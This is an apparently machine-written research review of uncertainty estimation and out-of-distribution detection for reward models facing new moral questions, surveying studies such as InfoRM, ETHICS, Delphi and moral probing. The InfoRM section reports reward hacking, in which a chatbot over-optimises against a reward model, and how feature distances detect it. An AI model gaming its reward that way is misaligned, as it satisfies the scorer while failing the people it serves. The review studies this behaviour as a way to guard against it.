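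Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, studied CenterLoss, a penalty that pulls each example's features towards the mean of its class. A distance-based detector treats an input as new if its features fall far from these class clusters. On a CIFAR-10 network, removing the penalty raised the average AUROC from 0.9366 to 0.9483, while accuracy barely changed (93.4 to 93.1 per cent). Ray suggests that overly tight clusters distort the covariance matrix and shrink the space between classes, where new inputs might otherwise stand out.

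The same detector computed Mahalanobis distance from two layers, an early one that captures texture and a late one that captures meaning. With CenterLoss kept, using only the late layer lowered the AUROC from 0.9366 to 0.9270. Both comparisons come from a single run each. Across five runs of the version with CenterLoss, the AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.0085, so differences of about 0.01 could be due to chance.

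The complete system scored much higher than plain Mahalanobis distance (0.679) and an ensemble (0.883). However, its backbone was more accurate than the one used for the plain Mahalanobis score, and the system learned from examples of house numbers and random noise how to combine several signals. One of the three test sets also consisted of house numbers, though the images were different. The house-number examples may not have mattered much, because a version that learned only from noise scored about the same, at 0.9377.

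### An argument that OOD detectors answer the wrong question

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that no such adjustment can fix the underlying problem. A feature-based detector measures whether an input produces atypical features, and a confidence-based one measures whether the network's prediction is uncertain among the familiar labels. Neither measures whether the input comes from a different source. For example, learning to tell cars from trucks doesn't require a network to learn what distinguishes a dog from both, so it may classify a dog as a truck with high confidence.

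In one experiment, a network was trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then shown dogs. Its features for dogs and cats largely overlapped, and Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

They also measured how much of the failure any detector could avoid. They trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, giving it information that no real detector would have. They counted the mistakes this "oracle" still made as irreducible error. On a difficult set of images outside ImageNet's classes, that error was above 5 per cent even for a very large vision model pretrained on internet-scale data. An oracle with a nonlinear boundary might do somewhat better, so the figure isn't a strict limit on how well the features can separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones.

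Much of the remaining error came from irrelevant features, because Mahalanobis distance adds up deviations in every direction, including many unrelated to the novelty. When Li and colleagues used the unfamiliar images to choose the most informative directions, the AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average. But the best directions for one dataset made detection worse on others, so a developer can't choose them in advance without knowing what kind of novelty to expect.

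Li and colleagues criticise last-layer Laplace directly. They fitted it to features from an ImageNet network, with aeroplanes, dogs and trucks as the three classes. As they added training data, the posterior narrowed and OOD detection worsened until it was nearly as poor as that of a network without error bars. They argue that if epistemic uncertainty were the right signal, unlimited familiar data would imply that nothing unfamiliar exists.

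The experiment used the model's confidence as its detector, so it gives only limited evidence about u. When u shrinks towards zero everywhere, averaging over the posterior no longer changes the predicted probabilities, but the ranking of inputs by u can remain useful or even improve. In the toy model, for example, more comparisons about feelings shrink the error bar for a familiar question but not for a secret with its own feature.

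Giving the network examples of unfamiliar inputs helps only when later inputs resemble those examples. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more than cups. A reward model trained to flag a few kinds of new moral question would probably have the same difficulty with other kinds.

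Aldomà and colleagues cite this critique to support their proposal to model p(x | D), the distribution of inputs, separately. Feature density is one way to do that, and it avoids a limit they derive for ensembles. Under the usual entropy measure, the epistemic uncertainty of an ensemble with M members is at most log M, or 1.61 for five members, so different degrees of novelty can look the same.

However, Li and colleagues reject density as a solution too. Whether an input is more likely to come from a new source depends on the ratio p(x | new)/p(x), and density gives only the denominator. In their one-dimensional example, familiar inputs follow a Gaussian around 0 and new ones a Gaussian around 2, both with variance 1. A perfect model of the familiar inputs assigns −2 and 2 the same density, although 2 is much more likely to be new. Using that density to detect new inputs gives an AUROC of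 0.855. Ranking inputs from low to high gives 0.921, but choosing that ranking requires knowing that new inputs tend to be larger.

*Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes itself as complementary to this critique and reports a similar gap between an oracle and practical detectors on other data. It also shows that some apparent failures come from errors in the tests. One benchmark had put a class from the training data into its supposedly unfamiliar set, so it penalized detectors for correctly scoring that class as familiar. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911.

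### Text and pretrained language models

Language models can also be confident about text from other sources. Li and colleagues tested BART, a language model trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, on two datasets from outside its training data. They set a confidence threshold that accepted 95 per cent of familiar examples. The same threshold accepted more than 95 per cent of the examples from one dataset and more than 92 per cent from the other, compared with 95 per cent for a detector that guessed at random.

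Confidence may be justified here, because one of the datasets, SNLI, poses the same task in different kinds of sentences, and a good model should do well on those too. The test also measured only confidence, so it doesn't show whether the features were unusual.

Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023), in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, found that distance-based detectors using a pretrained language model's features identified text from a different domain almost perfectly, and better than detectors using features fine-tuned on the familiar task. Fine-tuning shapes the features around that task, so it can remove signs of novelty that the pretrained features contained.

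This seems to conflict with the reward-model experiments, in which features trained on preferences gave better scores and error bars on standard tests. But a developer using LoRA could use both kinds of features, because switching off the adapters recovers the pretrained ones. The same network could score an answer with the adapters on and measure its novelty with them off, though this would require a second pass.

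However, a change of domain is an easy kind of novelty to detect. Legal contracts and film reviews differ in vocabulary and style, whereas two questions about a friend's secret may differ only in one morally important fact.

### Unusual features in reward models

*InfoRM* (2024) takes almost the opposite approach to SNGP, because it deliberately discards information. Between the backbone and the score it inserts a small set of features S, and trains them to maximise

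I(S; Y) − β I(X; S | Y)

where X is the question and answer, Y the annotators' choice, and I the mutual information. The first term rewards features that predict the choice, and the second penalises any other information about the text. In practice, the network outputs a mean m and a variance v for each feature, and the penalty per feature is ½(m² + v − 1 − log v). This is zero when m = 0 and v = 1 for every input, so a feature that doesn't help to predict preferences turns into pure noise.

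*InfoRM* aims to prevent reward hacking, another name for over-optimisation, and found that over-optimised answers tend to be outliers among its compressed features. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, extended the finding to four language models and fifteen datasets. They fitted a Gaussian to the features of answers from the chatbot before reinforcement learning and computed the Mahalanobis distance of later answers from it. Answers that GPT-4 identified as reward hacking had much larger distances than the others. Standard reward models didn't show this pattern.

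Li and colleagues' results suggest that discarding information makes outliers easier to see because irrelevant directions add noise to the Mahalanobis distance, and *InfoRM* removes many of them. But training treats a relevant feature that no comparison tested the same way as an irrelevant one. If none of the annotators' choices depended on secrecy, the penalty would push secrecy out of S.

Miao and colleagues then subtracted a multiple of the distance from the reward during training. On Llama 2 7B, with GPT-4 as the judge, this beat the usual penalty for departing from the original chatbot by 57 per cent to 13 on helpfulness prompts and by 30 to 24 on harmlessness prompts; the rest were ties. It also beat *InfoRM* without a penalty, by 28 to 24 on helpfulness and 39 to 16 on harmlessness. The distance penalty therefore helps, though on helpfulness prompts most of the improvement over a standard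 reward model came from the compressed features.

Because the reference data are the chatbot's earlier answers, this distance shows whether a new answer differs from them, not whether annotators ever judged an answer like it. The method also checks answers one at a time, flagging those more extreme than 99 per cent of the reference Gaussian. But some reward hacking consists of ordinary answers that become too frequent, as when lists spread through the chatbot's answers in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments. The method is unlikely to flag an answer for containing a list, however many other answers contain one.

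Distance and ensemble disagreement can also move in opposite directions. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, trained a chatbot with 14 billion weights at three levels of caution, where more caution meant staying closer to the original chatbot. They scored the answers with three smaller reward models and measured the cosine distance between each answer's features and the average features of the reward models' training data. From the least to the most cautious chatbot, the distance fell from 0.175 to 0.163, while the standard deviation of the three scores rose from 1.80 to 2.09. The answers looked more familiar, but the reward models disagreed about them more. (The paper's introduction and conclusion nevertheless describe the cautious chatbot's answers as further from the training data.)

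The result is weak evidence at best. With only three settings, a quantity unrelated to caution would fall in a given order by chance one time in six. The disagreement may also include harmless constant offsets between the reward models' scores. Cosine distance from an average is a crude measure of novelty because it ignores the covariance. The faint secret at (1, 0.05) has a cosine distance of only about 0.001 from (1, 0), although its Mahalanobis distance was five standard deviations. The answers might have looked less familiar under a better measure.

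### Unfamiliar topics and unfamiliar moral questions

A situation can be new without raising any doubt about values, so even a perfect measure of novelty would not measure that doubt. Suppose a beekeeper asks whether it is all right to sell honey that contains a banned pesticide as organic. If the training data contain nothing about beekeeping, the features may be very unusual, but we don't need more comparisons about bees to know that the answer is no. The street scenes that networks labelled correctly in simulated rain are the same kind of case.

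The reverse also happens. Someone asks a chatbot to write their mother a birthday message in their brother's voice, and mentions that the brother died last spring. Requests for birthday messages are very familiar, and that may dominate the features. But few annotators can have considered the moral question of whether to write this one. A larger backbone would probably register the brother's death, but the distance would grow only in proportion to how unusual that fact is, regardless of how much it matters.

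A topic can be familiar even when the training data contain no evidence about the value at stake. In the earlier case of 100 training pairs in which both answers kept a secret, secrecy would be thoroughly familiar by Mahalanobis distance, although the comparisons provided no information about its weight. The last-layer error bar correctly reflects that uncertainty, but it is wrong for the faint secret, which the distance can catch, so there is a reason to compute both.

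How much the false alarms matter depends on what a developer does with them. If unusual features trigger a request for more comparisons, the beekeeper's question takes up a few minutes of an annotator's time. If the developer subtracts the distance from the reward, answers on an unusual topic all lose about the same amount, so their ranking hardly changes. But the penalty also discourages a good answer that is unlike anything the chatbot wrote before, and a new moral question may need such an answer.

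## What has been tested on moral cases?

No study appears to have compared last-layer Laplace, full-network Laplace, ensembles and representation-level methods on new moral situations. In the closest work, some researchers have tested models on unusual or contested moral cases, but mostly using only a plain network's confidence. Others have altered language models' uncertainty on moral dilemmas, or looked for moral categories in the models' hidden states.

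### Clear and contested cases in ETHICS

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced ETHICS, a collection of more than 130,000 examples about justice, duties, virtues, well-being and commonsense morality, in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*. For the part on well-being, they trained networks to score how pleasant a scenario is, using pairs of scenarios that people had ranked. They used the Bradley–Terry loss, so these networks closely resemble reward models.

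ETHICS has an ordinary test set and a hard one, which the researchers filtered to reduce superficial cues to the answer. On short and long stories about everyday morality, RoBERTa-large, a leading language model at the time, classified 90.4 per cent of the ordinary examples correctly and 63.4 per cent of the hard ones. The smaller BERT-base scored 86.5 per cent on the ordinary examples and 48.7 per cent on the hard ones, slightly worse than guessing. New topics alone would be unlikely to push a model below chance, so the hard set tests whether a model relies on misleading cues rather than how it handles a new kind of moral situation.

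Hendrycks and colleagues also collected about 1,000 stories that had divided Reddit users, and tested whether low confidence distinguished these from clear-cut stories. The AUROC was 0.69 for RoBERTa-large and below 0.6 for two other models. Even the best of these figures is hard to interpret, because the long training stories came only from cases where at least 95 per cent of voters agreed. The contested stories were therefore both disputed and unlike anything in training, and either could have lowered the models' confidence.

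### Separating disagreement from ignorance

Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2020), in *Scruples*, kept people's disagreements in their training data. Their collection has about 32,000 real-life anecdotes with 625,000 judgements of who was in the wrong. They point out that a prediction of 0.5 can mean either that half of all people would choose an answer or that there is a 50 per cent chance that everyone would.

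To separate the two, they changed the network's last layer so that it predicts a probability distribution over the vote share. With two possible answers, the layer outputs two positive numbers, α₁ and α₂. The expected share for the first answer is m = α₁/(α₁ + α₂), and the variance of the share is

m(1 − m) / (α₁ + α₂ + 1)

Outputs of (1, 1) and (50, 50) both predict an even split, but the standard deviation is 0.29 in the first case and 0.05 in the second.

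This layer could reveal some distinctions that last-layer Laplace misses. In the earlier jumper example, last-layer Laplace gave 60 per cent with little uncertainty because the features didn't record whether the friend had asked for an honest opinion. If several people had judged each case, the vote shares would cluster around 90 per cent where she had asked and 30 per cent where she hadn't, and the best fit would be roughly α = (1, 0.67), with a standard deviation of 0.3. With only one judgement per case, the loss depends on m alone, so the layer can't learn the spread.

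Like last-layer Laplace, though, this layer can't recognise a new case that has familiar features.

The new layer lowered RoBERTa's cross-entropy, the average loss on people's judgements, from 1.046 to 1.030 on the anecdotes. The best possible score was about 0.742. But an ordinary last layer trained on vote shares instead of majority verdicts did equally well on the development data (1.027 for both), so the gain seems to come from using all the votes. Lourie and colleagues did not test whether the model made more mistakes where its predicted distribution was wide.

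Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Model*, tried a similar separation in reward models. Each model predicts a mean and a variance for the score, and disagreement between several models serves as the epistemic part. Bradley–Terry training can't teach the variance, because random variation in a score raises the average loss, so training shrinks the variance towards zero however much people disagree. Lou and colleagues also conclude that it can't, but they argue that the variance's gradient is zero, when it is positive. They instead trained the variance on numerical ratings of qualities such as helpfulness. They tested the result on RewardBench, not on moral dilemmas.

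### Delphi's mistakes on unusual cases

*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) describes Delphi, a model trained on 1.7 million moral judgements from crowdworkers. Delphi was right on 92.8 per cent of unseen examples from the same collection, and on 88.7 per cent of 259 actions whose context the researchers had altered by hand. For example, it judged killing a bear to be wrong, but killing one to save a child to be okay.

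Delphi's failures were often bizarre. It condemned genocide but called it okay "if it creates jobs". It accepted practising the drums at 12:00 and 12:15 but called it rude at 12:30. It said torturing a cat was okay "if others don't see it". Jiang and colleagues suggest that innocuous phrases which usually accompany good actions can flip the verdict on a bad one. The genocide example combines two familiar parts in a new way. Jiang and colleagues list these verdicts without Delphi's confidence in them, so the examples don't show whether any error bar would have flagged the mistakes.

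Another of their experiments suggests that unfamiliar contexts matter more than the amount of data. A smaller model trained only on simple situations, about 7 per cent of the collection, did worse than one trained on a random 1 per cent that included situations with more context.

### Random dropout and the trolley problem

In *Dropouts in Confidence* (AAAI 2026), Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues altered the uncertainty of 32 open language models, including versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma. They used dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people decided whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should hit. The dilemmas vary nine attributes, such as the number of people, their age and whether they are crossing legally.

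For each dilemma, the researchers measured the probability p that each model would answer "Case 1" rather than "Case 2". They then applied dropout at rates of 5 and 10 per cent inside the models' attention layers, which control how much each word draws on the others.

To measure agreement with people, the researchers had each model decide 10,000 more dilemmas and calculated how much each of nine attributes changed the chance of being spared. They then compared each model's nine results with the human averages. At 10 per cent dropout, 24 of the 32 models moved closer to the human averages, seven moved away and one stayed the same. The distance fell from 0.703 to 0.550 for Llama-3.1-70B but rose from 0.958 to 1.066 for Qwen2.5-14B.

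Kwon and colleagues conclude that reducing overconfidence brings models closer to human preferences, but their own measurements make this doubtful. They used three quantities, where H is the entropy in bits (1 for a toss-up, 0 for certainty) and the averages run over dilemmas:

- total entropy, H(average p)
- conditional entropy, the average of H(p)
- mutual information, the first minus the second

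Three invented models show what these quantities measure:

| Probability of answering "Case 1" | Total | Conditional | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 in every dilemma | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 in 80% of dilemmas, 0 in the rest | 0.72 | 0 | 0.72 |
| 1 in half of the dilemmas, 0 in the rest | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Only the first model is ever undecided, and conditional entropy measures this indecision. In the experiment, dropout raised total entropy and mutual information but left conditional entropy almost unchanged, so on average the models were about as decisive on each dilemma as before. The change resembles the step from the second row to the third, where the answers become more evenly balanced between the two cases. Dropout may have weakened a tendency to choose "Case 1" or "Case 2" regardless of who was in danger, which would also bring a model's answers closer to people's.

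The study did not measure epistemic uncertainty, because it calculated the mutual information between the dilemma and the answer. Epistemic uncertainty is the mutual information between the model's weights and the answer to a single dilemma. To estimate it, the researchers would have had to run each dilemma repeatedly with different random dropout and compare the answer probabilities. If two runs gave probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 for the same answer, the average would have an entropy of 1 bit and each run 0.47 bits, so the other 0.53 bits would come from the change in weights. Attention dropout also changes the features, so this measurement would include some of the uncertainty that last-layer methods omit.

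Of the five kinds of value uncertainty, conditional entropy comes closest to measuring disagreement between people. But it can't distinguish a well-founded prediction that people will disagree from ignorance.

### Does confidence follow human disagreement?

An older test gave encouraging results. *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023) used 687 scenarios in which one action was clearly better and 680 ambiguous ones. According to Shi and Scherrer's summary, *Evaluating LLM Responses to Moral Scenarios* (2024), most models were uncertain in the ambiguous scenarios, although a few large commercial models shared clear preferences.

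More recent comparisons with human votes are less favourable. Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, took 1,618 dilemmas from Reddit, rewrote them to make memorised answers less likely, and asked each model for as many judgements as people had given. They compared the share of "acceptable" verdicts from models with the share from people. The shares were close where people agreed. On the most contested dilemmas, GPT models' shares differed from people's by about 0.34 on average, because the models often repeated the same verdict. With about 32 judgements per dilemma, chance alone would produce a difference of roughly 0.10.

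Russo and colleagues also pooled the answers of ten models from six families. This seems to be the closest anyone has come to testing a cross-family ensemble on moral cases. The pooled answers were closer to the human shares than those of any single model, with an average difference of 0.22 compared with 0.25 for the best GPT models. The difference was still about 0.30 on the most contested dilemmas, so the pool reproduced only part of the disagreement between people.

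*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern when models chose which of two patients should receive a kidney. People chose the less popular patient 17 per cent of the time, while the models did so between 0.2 and 6 per cent of the time. The models seldom chose a coin flip, even when offered one. Fine-tuning on a small number of human decisions made them express more indecision but did not fully reproduce the human pattern.

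These tests measure how much a model's answers vary, which isn't quite the same as how well it can predict people's answers. A model that always recommends the patient most people would choose might still correctly estimate that 17 per cent of people would disagree.

Variation in a model's repeated answers carries some information about their reliability, though a stable verdict can still be wrong. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) put 2,939 Reddit dilemmas to four models repeatedly, then made nearly 30,000 altered versions. The more a model's verdicts varied on the original, the more likely an alteration was to change its verdict. The correlation ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek V3, so this variation explains between 5 and 24 per cent of the differences in stability.

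Inspect Evals' *MORU* benchmark includes situations that are new to everyone. It has 67 questions in each of three languages, and about half, from a set called Europa, involve weighing the goals of human missions against the welfare of organisms that may be sentient. *MORU a benchmark for generalized moral compassion* reports overall scores from 67.6 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 84.4 for GPT-5.2. All the models were weak on intellectual humility and on precaution towards novel entities. These scores measure how models respond to uncertainty, so they don't show whether a numerical error bar would widen.

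### Moral information in hidden states

Last-layer error bars depend on the features, so it matters what moral information a pretrained model's hidden states contain. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained linear probes (simple classifiers on a network's internal activations) for six moral concerns, such as care, fairness and loyalty. Each probe yields a direction in the space of hidden states. The directions were distinct but related, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.22 to 0.27, where 1 would mean all six were the same.

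Reblitz-Richardson then trained probes on dilemmas that set two concerns against each other. The probes reached 94.2 per cent accuracy, and most of each probe's direction lay outside the plane formed by the directions for the two separate concerns. Reblitz-Richardson interprets this as a representation of moral tension itself. But the probes only had to distinguish dilemmas from neutral sentences, not from moral cases without a conflict. They might have relied on other features of the dilemmas, which a language model had written. A stronger test would be whether a probe can predict how evenly people split on cases about topics it was not trained on.

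*Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) uses probes to recover the mix of five ethical frameworks in each step of a model's reasoning. This mix doesn't measure doubt, since someone can weigh several considerations and still be sure of the result.

*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) is the most careful study of what such components respond to. The researchers wrote pairs of short phrases that differ in a moral standard, in another standard such as etiquette or prudence, or in a quality that involves no judgement of conduct. Five annotators who didn't know the intended categories checked the pairs, and 227 were kept.

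In all 14 models tested, the attention heads that moved moral verdicts also moved other kinds of judgement. The models still contained information about the kind of judgement. When a prompt asked what a phrase was "a matter of", they gave the highest probability to the annotators' standard in 81 to 92 per cent of cases. But removing the direction that carried this information weakened moral verdicts by only 2 to 11 per cent in seven of the eight models tested this way.

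So a backbone can represent the difference between a theft and a rude remark even when its verdicts barely depend on that difference. A last-layer error bar could still respond to the difference, as long as it isn't as faint in the features as the weak secret was in the toy model.

Liga and colleagues also found that many internal features which seemed to detect moral content mostly responded to the word "morally". A probe for moral uncertainty could similarly respond to words such as "dilemma" rather than to the uncertainty itself.

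### Why moral cases are harder than photographs

Suppose that a value model judges these two cases:

- My friend asked me not to tell her flatmate that she was ill. I told him.
- My friend asked me not to tell her flatmate that she was infectious. I told him.

Only one word differs, but in the second case the secret puts someone else at risk. Suppose 90 per cent of annotators condemn the first disclosure and 50 per cent condemn the second.

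People agree that a house number is not a photograph of a cat, but there is no agreed answer for the second disclosure. Researchers could score the model against the 50 per cent figure, but the figure depends on whom they ask. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) raises this objection to Delphi, which can only approximate the judgements of the population that supplied its training data. Even on the clear-cut everyday cases in ETHICS, annotators in India agreed with the labels only 93.9 per cent of the time.

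Small changes in wording are a second difficulty, as they were for methods that preserve distances between inputs. They can also change a model's verdict when the moral facts stay the same. In ETHICS, RoBERTa-large scored a cup described as half full at 0.2 and one described as half empty at −1.7. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) also describes Delphi as sensitive to phrasing.

Suppose the model gives 50 per cent for the second case. It may have learned from many similar cases that people split over breaking a promise to protect someone. Or it may never have received feedback on such a case, and two irrelevant cues cancelled out by chance. The prediction is equally accurate either way, so we can't tell from the vote share alone whether its error bar should have been narrow or wide.

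### A test that could separate the causes

Researchers could separate these explanations by controlling what the model is trained on and collecting more than one kind of label. They would first remove every case in which a risk of infection affects the verdict from the training comparisons, while keeping other cases about illness and secrets. The backbone's pretraining text will have covered infection, so the cases would be new relative to the feedback but not to everything the model was trained on.

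They would then ask perhaps 50 people to judge each test case. If the population were evenly split, three annotators would still all agree by chance a quarter of the time. With 50, the standard error on an even split is about 7 percentage points. Each person would also say how sure they were and which fact decided their judgment, which would help distinguish people who are torn from groups who firmly disagree. *Beyond Human Judgment* (2025) has already used Bayesian models of annotator disagreement on moral texts, so the statistical tools exist.

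To check for a missing concept, the researchers would train a new linear head on the frozen features, using several hundred labelled cases about infection. If it still couldn't distinguish new pairs like the one above, the features would lack a usable form of the distinction. Together, the labels would identify four situations:

| Situation | People's verdicts | Relevant training cases | Can a new head learn the distinction? | Suitable error bar |
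|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar disagreement | Split | Many | Yes | Narrow, around an even split |
| New but clear | Agree | None | Yes | Wide until feedback arrives |
| New and contested | Split | None | Yes | Wide until feedback arrives |
| Missing concept | Either | Any number | No | Wide, even after more feedback |

The researchers could then compare all the methods on the same backbones and training data. The fairest comparison would use new and familiar cases to which the model gives the same predicted probability. Plain confidence would have an AUROC of 0.5 on these cases, so any better result would have to come from the error bar. For an ensemble across model families, the cases would need to be matched separately for each backbone, because otherwise the ensemble's advantage might come from better predictions.

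The test would also need controls. Cases that raise familiar moral questions about unfamiliar topics, such as the mislabelled honey, would show whether a method merely detects unusual subjects. The pairs should use the same sentence frame and avoid cue words, as Liga and colleagues' pairs do. In *Discerning What Matters*, Snoswell and Lazar criticise existing tests for pointing out the morally relevant facts and for rarely checking whether a model recognises that it needs more information. A third version of the case could therefore say only that the friend had been to hospital. The right response might then be to ask why, and a good error bar should be wide enough to lead the model to ask.
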